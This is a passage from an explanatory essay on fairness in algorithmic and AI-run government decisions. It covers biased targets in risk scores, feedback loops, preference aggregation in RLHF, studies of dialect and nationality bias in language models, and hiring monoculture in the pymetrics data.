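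Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected very little of this. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 29.2%. This is only one programme at one hospital, but it is some evidence against relying on a person at the end of the process to notice what the software gets wrong.

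Researchers have since studied how the error could have been caught earlier. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is easy to measure and the predictions were good. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* reports more encouraging results for a method called AEquity, which compares possible targets before anyone builds a full system. The researchers applied it to 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients, and concluded that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target. A hospital could run a check this small, but it would still need to suspect that race mattered and have some measure of illness besides cost.

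*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine which facts about a patient a risk score should include. Adding facts can do harm when the score predicts the wrong target. Living two hours from a clinic reduces what a patient spends without making the patient any healthier. A model given the distance will predict spending better and rank remote patients lower.

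Past human decisions can be bad targets too. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its earlier admissions decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors apparently had.

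### How a group can vanish from the data

So far the data have stayed still. In practice engineers retrain many systems on the people who use them, and people who get bad service may stop using them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the cycle with a simple equation:

users next round = (users this round × share who stay) + newcomers

The share of a group that stays falls as the group's error rate rises. In the benefits office example, suppose that people who get a wrong decision never return, and that 57 new majority claimants and 5 new minority claimants arrive each round. Under model B, the same numbers leave, so both groups stay the same size. Under model A, the 50 minority claimants fall to 35 after one round and 26 after two, and eventually settle at about 12, while the majority grows towards 1,425. The minority's share of the data drops from 5% to below 1%, so fitting them improves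 the next model's average accuracy even less, and there are fewer examples of them to learn from.

Meanwhile, the office's own statistics would improve. Model A's overall error rate would fall from 5.8% to 4.3% only because the people it failed had gone, even though it treated nobody any better.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even to groups that start out equal. In one simulation, a model began with similar, high accuracy for two groups of equal size. Random variation alone then made one group or the other slightly smaller, and retraining favoured the larger one. In most runs, the smaller group's accuracy dropped sharply after about 300 rounds.

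Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, ignores everyone whose loss is below a certain threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, a person with a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, one with 0.7 counts for 0.04 and one with 0.9 counts for 0.16. Training therefore focuses on the people the model serves worst. Engineers have to decide how small a group they want to protect, but they do not need to know who belongs to which group. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%, and accuracy was 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the data.

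The researchers also tested the robust method on people, using an autocomplete keyboard for writing tweets. They trained models on 366,361 tweets, mixing African-American English and Standard American English in five different proportions, and built one ordinary and one robust model for each mix. A thousand paid online workers each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using the keyboard. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share of workers willing to continue from 70% to 85%. Results for Standard American English declined slightly. The researchers assigned the dialects, so workers weren't necessarily typing in their own. The changes over time were simulated from the survey answers because running the real cycle would have been too expensive.

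A welfare office is very different from an autocomplete keyboard, and Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans, criminal justice and admissions. The people with the highest losses may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination, or even a real group, because a file full of typing errors also produces a high loss. Statisticians traditionally discard strange records for that reason, while this method gives them extra weight. A pension office that adopted it might pay more attention to the sailor with six flags, or it might spend its effort on a clerk's decimal-point errors.

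The guarantee also weakens as the group shrinks. To protect a group, the method trains the system to handle every population within a certain statistical distance of the real one. The formula for that distance gives 16 for a group that makes up a fifth of the population and 9,801 for one that makes up a hundredth. At a distance that large, the training may mostly help unlucky members of the majority.

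People can't switch to a rival tax office, so the cycle would work differently in a state. Some would still drop out by giving up on a form or an appeal. Cen and Raghavan describe a hypothetical case that doesn't depend on anyone dropping out. A welfare algorithm wrongly classes a few people as likely fraudsters, and the agency refuses them, so it never learns that they would have been honest recipients. Future models are trained on the people it accepted, and continue to refuse the others.

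### When more patrols record more crime

In policing, the group that is harmed can appear too often in the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, imagines police who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. The police record more offences there than elsewhere, so a system trained on their records rates the neighbourhood as dangerous.

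In a hypothetical city, two districts each have 1,000 offences a year, and each patrol records 20 of them. Because of an old prejudice, the police begin with six patrols in the first district and four in the second, so they record 120 offences in the first and 80 in the second. If a system then divides the patrols in proportion to recorded crime, it sends six and four again. The prejudice now looks like a real difference in crime, and later records will show the same difference, but the gap does not grow.

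The error does grow if the system moves one patrol each year to whichever district has the higher count. After four years all ten patrols are in the first district, and the records show no crime in the second. So a detail of the allocation rule can determine whether a feedback loop amplifies an error or only preserves it. Real police also learn of crimes from victims who call them, which slows the loop, and patrols may deter some offences.

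More data of the same kind would not help the first district, because it already supplies most of the records. The police would need a measure of crime that does not depend on where they patrol, such as a survey of victims.

### Small groups and mixed groups

Even a scheme with no wrong predictions can treat small groups very differently. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) examines agencies that sort people into categories by need and serve the neediest category first. It assumes that nobody suffers discrimination within a category, and still finds that relative gaps between groups can grow without limit as resources shrink.

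Suppose a city has 100 homeless people in its high-risk category and 200 in its medium-risk category. These include 20 young people who have left foster care, 10 in each category, and 20 elderly refugees, all at medium risk. The city houses the high-risk people first and shares any remaining places equally among the medium-risk people.

| Places available | Care leavers housed | Refugees housed | Ratio |
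|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 200 | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| 110 | 52.5% | 5% | 10.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 0% | no finite value |

Every row uses the same ranking, and only the budget changes. Moon and Guha compare this with a weighted scheme, in which each category gets a fixed share of the places. If the city reserved half the places for each category, care leavers would be one and a half times as likely as refugees to get one in all but the best-funded years. With 110 places, though, this scheme would house only 55 of the 100 people at highest risk, while the strict ranking would house all 100. The model can't show which scheme is better, but it suggests that an official who tests a ranking in a well-funded year will learn little about how small groups would fare under it when money is short.

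Moon and Guha are particularly concerned with people who belong to several groups at once, such as disabled refugee women. An agency that wants to check every such combination will soon find too few people in each. Three categories of gender, six of ethnicity, five of age, two of disability, three of migration status and six of religion give 3,240 combinations. With 50,000 claimants, the average combination would contain about 15 people, and many would be empty.

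Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that this "exploding subgroup" problem is serious mainly in the abstract, because in a real case researchers can use their knowledge of the setting to identify which combinations matter. When Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the idea of intersectionality, the study of how forms of discrimination combine, she needed to consider only Black and White men and women to make her point.

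The argument works well for forms of discrimination whose history is already known, but less well for harms nobody has foreseen. Before the lawsuit in Arkansas, few people would have thought to compare cerebral palsy with other conditions. Wang also points out that the standard categories leave some people out. Fairness research usually divides people into Black and White and into men and women. Other racial groups in the United States are often large enough for the existing methods, but it is unclear whether to count multiracial people as a separate group or as part of another. Non-binary people, by definition, should not be grouped with either men or women. Both papers are theoretical, so they show how small groups could fare badly but don't measure how often they do.

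### The right to be an exception

Most of these remedies require a group that somebody can name or at least count, so they do not help the sailor. Cen and Raghavan note that exceptions do not match demographic groups neatly, and that a different rule would have different exceptions. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that an AI system can create new classes of people, and most anti-discrimination statutes do not cover these classes unless they correlate with a protected trait.

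Cen and Raghavan propose that individuals should have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. An agency could no longer defend a decision just by saying that its system is 95% accurate, because accuracy is an average. Before doing someone serious harm, the agency would have to be confident that the rule suits that person, and the worse the harm, the more confident it would have to be. They model this on American sentencing law, in which the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences in 1976 because a punishment so severe requires attention to the individual's character and circumstances.

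The agency would have to consider three things in advance: how much harm the decision could do, how much the system knows about the person, and how uncertain the prediction remains. The last two are separate because some uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, not from missing facts. In an extreme example from Cen and Raghavan, even a system with every available fact about a newborn could not justify confining the child for life as a future murderer.

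Extra detail can also make a prediction less reliable. A hospital may find thousands of past patients who match a new patient's age, height and weight, but none who also match the patient's weight in every earlier year of life.

The right does not depend on proving a mistake. A judge who denies bail will never find out whether the defendant would have come to court. Sentencing people by coin toss would be unacceptable even though it would sometimes give the correct answer. An agency could also respect the right and still make mistakes. This answers the worry that everyone who disliked a decision would claim to be exceptional and nothing could ever be decided.

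### Who judges that a case is exceptional?

The agency makes the first judgment, because it has to write the justification. A person who disagrees could then go to court, under a procedure that Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment law. The claimant would have to show that the agency had neglected harm, individual information or uncertainty. The agency could reply that doing better would take significant resources or harm others disproportionately, and the claimant could answer by proposing an alternative that avoids both.

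The proposal aims to shift the burden of proof to the agency, but the claimant still has to act first, and needs to know something about the system to do so. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after consulting a risk score. He did not know how the score worked because the method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning in part that he could have checked the information about himself. Cen and Raghavan object that he would have needed to check the training data. Their procedure would have helped him only if the justification had to be published in enough detail for him to challenge it.

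They also leave open how to measure harm, and advise a decision-maker to choose the less harmful option when too uncertain. This can work for bail or a fraud accusation, where the agency can hold back. It is harder in the rehabilitation scheme, where giving the shipowner the benefit of the doubt means taking a place from someone else.

The right also doesn't help everyone whom a system treats badly. The shipowner has a good claim because only three files resemble hers, and Robodebt's fruit picker would have had one too. But the retired bus driver has no claim on these grounds, because his complaint is about the target. The same is true of the Black patients whose costs the hospital's software predicted well.

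Human reviewers might not need to examine every case, which would be expensive. A department that decides two million cases a year and sends 1% of them to an official, for an hour each, needs roughly a dozen full-time officials. An AI agent could do some of this work too. Cen and Raghavan wrote that data-driven rules have fixed inputs and, unlike a judge, cannot take in a new kind of fact. That is less true of agents built on language models, which can at least read a letter from the sailor explaining the six flags. But they might not give it the right weight, since they will have seen few letters like it.

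The harder task is choosing which 1% of cases go to an official. If the system flags cases that look unlike its training data, it will flag the shipowner but miss the physiotherapy patient who needs 20 sessions, because his file looks exactly like those of patients who need 10.

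## Whose values would a governing AI follow when people disagree?

Even a system that predicted every case correctly would have to weigh people's conflicting wishes. The office worker who objects to ranking patients by their use to employers disagrees with the criterion, however accurately it is applied. Democracies usually settle such disagreements by majority rule, and people have long worried about how majorities treat everyone else.

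### The tyranny of the majority

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831, gave the best-known account of this worry in *Democracy in America*. He asked where an American could turn if the majority wronged him. Public opinion was the majority's opinion, the majority elected the legislature, and the jury was the majority sitting in court. In a footnote, he recalled asking a man in Pennsylvania why free Black men there did not use their right to vote. The man said they feared violence, and that officials could not protect them against a majority that despised them.

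The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a majority can oppress people without passing any law, through social disapproval in everyday life. He also wanted proportional representation in Parliament so that minorities could elect some of its members.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) borrows the phrase to describe simple plurality voting on how a model should behave. An AI-run society might never hold such a vote, but its systems would still need a rule for combining people's differing preferences into one choice. Economists call this preference aggregation. The choice of rule can matter more to a minority than the group's size does.

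### Ninety winners and ten losers

Suppose a town of 100 equally well-off people considers moving all public services online. The change would save 90 of them an hour a month each. The other ten cannot use a computer and would each lose 20 hours a month, or five if the town keeps a telephone line.

| Rule | Ten people lose 20 hours each | Ten people lose 5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Adopt (90 to 10) | Adopt (90 to 10) |
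| Sum of gains and losses | Reject (−110 hours) | Adopt (+40 hours) |
| Protect whoever ends up worst off | Reject | Reject |

The vote comes out the same in both columns because it doesn't measure how much anyone loses. The sum includes those losses, but following it can still leave ten people worse off so that 90 can save an hour. With the telephone line, the winners could make up the whole loss by each giving 33 minutes a month to help the others, and then nobody would have reason to object, but the sum doesn't require them to do this.

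The third rule also has problems. If everyone in the town had equal free time, it would block a change that took one minute from one person, however much everyone else gained. It also protects the worst-off, who aren't always the people who would lose the most. If the ten had started with much more free time than their neighbours and still had much more after the change, the rule would ignore their loss.

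To apply the sum, an AI system would need to know how many hours each person would gain or lose. If it asked people, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

### How RLHF combines ratings

Companies that build language models already face this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. Software then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

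probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, while keeping it fairly close to its original behaviour.

The formula treats disagreement as random error around one true score, much as Quetelet treated human variety, but people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. If 60% of raters firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B, the formula gives the same scores as it would if every rater were unsure and chose A 60% of the time.

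Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this procedure ranks answers by Borda count, a voting method that here scores each answer by its average share of support in head-to-head comparisons with the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited ratings, pairs drawn evenly from the whole list of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

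Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain the reason in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the scores fit as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by their real win rates. Developers can therefore end up with this voting rule even when they mean to take no position on how to combine preferences, as An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

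Real reward models do not meet these conditions. They use one set of internal numbers to score a wide range of answers, so correcting one score shifts others. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that training can make a simple kind of reward model rank the worse of two answers higher, even when every rater agrees which is better. The proof does not show how often this happens.

### A compromise on public holidays

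Suppose a governing AI must choose a country's public holidays, and citizens compare three proposals in pairs. Proposal A recognises only the majority religion's festivals. Proposal B adds leave for the minority's festivals. Proposal C abolishes religious holidays. The majority, 60% of citizens, ranks them A, B, C. The other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Proposal | Support against A | Support against B | Support against C | Average |
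|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B wins, although A beats both other options head to head. This result is much better for the minority than a vote would produce. Halpern and colleagues describe the method as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. This helps compromises, but an old criticism is that it also favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

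On this list, the compromise wins only when the minority is larger than a third of the country, so smaller minorities lose this protection. If the minority made up 30%, A would average 70% and B only 65%.

The result also depends on which answers are on the list. Without C, which almost nobody wants, B loses to A by 60 to 40. If the list kept C but had five wordings of A, and people were indifferent between them, each wording would average 53% and B 50%. In RLHF a language model usually writes the candidate answers, and it may well produce many paraphrases of the most common view. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but somebody has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

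A routine step in preparing the data could also undo the compromise. Developers often treat dissent among raters as noise and replace each split with the majority's choice. After that change, A would win both its contests outright and come first, so an engineer who meant only to clean a dataset would have changed the holiday law.

Finally, members of the majority could lie. If they claimed to prefer C to B, A would average 60%, C 50% and B 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. Someone paid to compare chatbot answers has little to gain from lying, but citizens choosing their own holidays might have a lot to gain.

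### What a comparison leaves out

With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, if mentioning the grant lowers the welfare of 80 students by 1 each and raises that of 20 students by 50 each, it raises total welfare by 920, even though students prefer the answer without it by four to one.

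The ratings do not record how much each person cares. In the town that wants to move its services online, residents who answered consistently would split 90 to 10 whether the losers faced a loss of five hours or 20, so no method of counting those answers could distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues similarly note that when a population is evenly split, one comparison per rater cannot distinguish people who hardly care from two camps with strong opposing preferences.

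Inconsistent raters reveal slightly more about what matters to them, because they presumably choose more carefully and make fewer errors when a lot is at stake. Oddly, this means the worst possible loss of welfare grows as raters become more decisive. Asking each rater two questions instead of one would, under certain conditions, be enough to work out how preferences are distributed. The time people take to answer could also help.

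Measuring strength of feeling is also risky because the people who feel most strongly may be fanatics. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits how much such people can influence the result, but it limits the low-income students in the same way.

The majority among the raters may not be the majority in the country. If a government builds its agents on a model trained elsewhere, the preferences of foreign raters could determine how those agents act in cases the government's instructions don't cover.

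### From 51% of raters to nearly every answer

Researchers appear to disagree about what RLHF does with a narrow majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if slightly more than half of raters prefer one of two answers, the trained model will always give that answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove instead, in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, that the model's effect is the same, on average, as picking a random rater for each question and following that person's choice.

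Both can be right, because they assume different amounts of training after the scores are fitted. In the idealised formula that Halpern and colleagues give, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β × score), where β measures how hard the developer pushes towards high scores. If a model starts out equally likely to give A or B, it ends up giving A this often:

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
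|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, the model reproduces the division among raters, as in the random-rater result, but with a large β, the view of a 49% minority almost disappears from its output. So a technical setting that most citizens would never hear of could determine whether the AI still reflects their view.

A low β would not clearly be an improvement in a tax office. A chatbot can give different people different answers, but two taxpayers with identical accounts shouldn't get different bills because the system sampled a different rater for each of them.

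Sometimes no single ranking can match what most people prefer. Suppose a third of people rank three policies A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a circle, so no set of scores for the policies can fit them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model with a more detailed picture of the answers can run into more of these circles, because it distinguishes options that a cruder model would treat as the same. In their experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An AI that understood everyone's wishes better might therefore find more conflicts between them.

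### Putting the least satisfied group first

One proposed remedy applies the worst-group rule to preferences instead of errors. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single reward model must misrepresent a group by some minimum amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the raters shrinks. In an experiment with GPT-2, a small early language model, most of the preference data favoured cheerful film reviews and a minority favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF trained the model to write cheerful reviews but not short ones.

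Their method sorts raters into groups by their choices. It makes a first guess at the groups, fits a reward model to each, moves each rater to the group whose model best predicts their choices, then repeats the last two steps. It then trains the language model to make the lowest group's score as high as possible. Suppose each citizen in the holiday example gets 2 points for a first choice, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. A and C each leave one group with 0, while B gives each group at least 1, so B wins however small the minority is.

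That strength is also the main objection, because a group that wanted to ban women from driving would have the same claim to protection as one that wanted a day off for its festival. The method also has to compare satisfaction between groups on a common scale, and engineers have to decide how many groups to look for. It would put the sailor with six flags in whichever group his answers happened to resemble.

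Separate reward models for separate groups can help even without a maximin rule. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried this on 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, split into three groups of 20 that preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. One pooled model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, which is worse than chance. Separate models predicted 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 percentage points to 9.6. The experiment shows that pooling can fail when groups want incompatible things. It did not test the effect of being outnumbered, because the group the paper calls the majority was the same size as each of the two it calls minorities.

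### Giving each group its share

Kim and colleagues propose a rule closer to Mill's proportional representation. The probability that a system picks a group's favourite option must be at least some fixed fraction of that group's share of the population. In the strictest version, the system would choose holiday proposal A 60% of the time and B 40%. A group would also gain little by lying, because its influence could not rise far above its share.

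Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares exactly. If half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every comparison is a tie and B is nobody's favourite. Every comparison is also a tie if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, but then B is the favourite of half the population. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate all the population shares that are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy that works reasonably well across that whole range. The designer can adjust a setting to shift the policy towards the option that beats all others head to head, but this makes the policy less proportional.

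The rule counts only first choices, so it gives no weight to a compromise that everybody ranks second. It also offers limited help to very small groups. If a sect makes up 1% of the country and a member asks how to bury her father, a proportional system may give her the sect's answer one time in a hundred.

A person with minority views would do better with a personalised system. Developers can't train a separate model for each user, so personalisation methods usually learn a few common dimensions of preference and place each person on them from a handful of ratings. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. It would presumably also fit poorly for someone whose values don't combine the common dimensions in any familiar way.

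Personalisation cannot settle some public decisions. A road, for example, can have only one speed limit. Even where the state could treat people differently, it would first have to record what each person values, and that record would put the office worker, whose opinion is a crime, at greater risk.

### A floor under every person

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider individuals as well as groups. They estimate what each person wants, predict how a model's choices would affect that person, and compare the result with choosing between the options at random. A person counts as harmed if the model's choices suit her less well than random ones would. The designer can then maximise total welfare on condition that nobody falls below a chosen minimum. Mathematically, this amounts to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

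Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on 2,387 people's choices between language-model answers. Ordinary RLHF, the random-rater method and even the rule that maximised total welfare each harmed some people. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose wishes conflicted with almost everyone else's.

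These results are calculations from recorded choices, not trials of a deployed system. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, 15 in this dataset, and the choices only concerned which answer someone preferred. Results also varied by topic. People who judged how to allocate kidneys or donated food mostly leaned the same way and differed in how strongly they felt, so there was less conflict to resolve.

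This is probably the most promising of the proposals for outliers, because the sailor could have his own floor without belonging to any group. But the system would have to know his preferences well enough. A floor set at the level of a coin toss is always achievable, but it is very low for a government. Few people would feel protected by a guarantee that their asylum case would go no worse, on average, than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors gains power, and they leave open who that should be.

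### Do current models treat people equally?

A finished model may not treat people as its raters intended, so researchers also test models directly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4, statements in African American English or Standard American English and asked about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often. When the researchers asked explicitly about Black people, the newer models gave much more favourable descriptions, so human feedback seems to have removed the open prejudice but not the hidden one.

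Those models are now old, but in 2025 Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found a similar problem in newer ones, which associated speakers of German dialects with negative traits. In their tests, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than showing it the dialect.

Bias can also run the other way. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that several leading models favoured Black over white job applicants and women over men once the test included realistic details about the employer, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. Instructions to avoid discrimination had seemed to work in simpler tests. An agency therefore can't assume that a model that passes a simple test will treat people equally in its own office, or predict which group it will disadvantage.

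The most widely discussed claim of this kind comes from *Utility Engineering*, a February 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and used the choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

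Critics object that a forced choice doesn't let the model answer that the lives are equal. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* that models' apparent values shift with small changes in how a test presents the question. The ratio can also exaggerate a preference. If a model barely distinguishes between saving ten people and saving 100, even a slight preference for one country will look like an exchange rate of ten to one. The result is weak evidence that a model has a stable ranking of nationalities, but it is a reason to check for unequal treatment. A government could test its own agent by running real case files through it twice, changing only the applicant's nationality.

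### What developers ask of their models

A model's values come from rules its developers write as well as from raters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should act where feasible in ways that people with very different values could reasonably accept, and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec calls for an objective point of view and a fair account of significant positions on contested questions. It also says the attention a position deserves depends on how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is.

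Which of these rules an AI follows could change how it treats a small group. A minority of any size can appeal to broad acceptability if its objection is reasonable. Giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance leaves less space for rare ones, which makes sense for a false claim about vaccines but less sense for an unusual way of mourning.

Using written principles does not solve the aggregation problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that somebody still has to combine people's views to write the principles, and that applying them takes discretion when two principles conflict. Safety rules also affect whose values count, because they exclude some views before the rest are combined. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what such rules exclude, who set them, and whether they silence some populations more than others.

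Both companies wrote their rules mainly for assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks. An assistant can describe several views on religious holidays and let the reader choose, but a ministry has to publish one calendar, and neither document gives a formula for choosing it.

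## What happens when one system makes every decision?

A country can have only one official calendar, but most decisions about people have never been that uniform. Thousands of caseworkers, recruiters and loan officers make their own judgments, so a person misjudged by one can often try another. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, so the next one is likely to repeat the mistake. The worst outcome for the individual is systemic rejection, in which every decision-maker they turn to refuses them.

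### The same refusals, concentrated on fewer people

Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to three offices, and every office wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the offices' errors are independent, the chance that all three refuse the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, so about one person would be refused everywhere. If the offices share one system, all three refuse the same 100 people.

| Refusals per person | Three independent offices | Three offices sharing one system |
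|---|---|---|
| None | 729 people | 900 people |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |
| Total refusals | 300 | 300 |

The average is 0.3 refusals per person in both columns, and each office is right 90% of the time in both, so no office could detect the difference in its own records. Under the shared system, 171 more people avoid refusal altogether, but 99 more are refused by all three offices. If one approval out of three is enough, as with a job or a loan, the first two refusals do little harm, but the third does a great deal because it leaves the person with no approval at all.

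Real offices fall somewhere between the two columns. The sailor with six flags never had three fully independent chances, because any clerk would find his work history odd.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, apply the idea to employers and lenders. They prove that firms can each gain by switching to a more accurate shared algorithm and still collectively hire worse people. They also mention the worry that some applicants could be rejected everywhere, but their proof doesn't address it.

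An invented example shows how. Two firms, choosing in random order, each hire one of three applicants. One applicant is excellent and the other two are equally poor. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the excellent applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. An algorithm that both firms can buy ranks her first 55% of the time, second 26% and last 19%, so it is slightly more accurate than either recruiter.

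If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless the algorithm ranks her last, so she is hired 81% of the time. If both use their recruiters, the first firm hires her half the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter judges independently and prefers her to the remaining poor applicant 65% of the time, which brings her total chance of being hired to 82.5%. Each firm is still more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both buy it.

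The loss in this example is small, and later work suggests that it usually would be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this general kind can lose, and concludes that monoculture in such a market does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But overall welfare can stay high even if the same few people lose out every time.

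Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, centred their 2022 argument on those people. They called systems that dominate a whole sector "algorithmic leviathans". According to Hedden and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Creel and Hellman proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending, and they object to systemic exclusion even when the people excluded belong to no recognised group. Theirs is therefore one of the few arguments in this area that cover outliers as fully as minorities.

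### Four million job applications

For years nobody could test the worry, because each employer sees only its own applicants. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the records of a vendor, pymetrics, which cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

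Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. On average, 41.8% of applications got no recommendation from the models, and employers typically rejected these without further consideration. Applicants did well by playing like existing staff, which presumably disadvantaged anyone who would do the job well in an unusual way.

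The researchers looked first at race. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes. But a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could show equal totals, so the researchers tested each position separately. Of the positions with enough data, 10.6% failed this standard for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. These positions attracted 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from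 Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

The gaps appeared even though the games did not openly involve race and pymetrics aimed to remove such gaps from each model. An example in New York City's guidance on auditing hiring algorithms appears to merge data from all of a vendor's clients, and an audit done that way would have missed the gaps.

The researchers then counted systemic rejections. Of the people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% for all four. Of those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% for all ten. If each model had rejected 41.8% of applicants at random, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounted for each position's rejection rate, and the real rate was significantly higher than this baseline at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the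 much-quoted 4% is about 20 people. The figure for four positions is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people.

Few of these applicants were scored by the same model twice, although 42 models served more than one company. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same gameplay. Pymetrics kept and reused each applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so one bad session could also hurt their later applications.

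It is harder to say how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline and two other economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom no company called back matched what chance predicts. But Kline's team wrote the applications to be equally appealing, so the companies had little reason to agree on which were weak. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judged them independently would still tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability, so they could not separate this effect from the vendor's.

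To see what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Pymetrics produced results for 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each of them. This is some evidence that the people rejected everywhere they applied were not simply unemployable.

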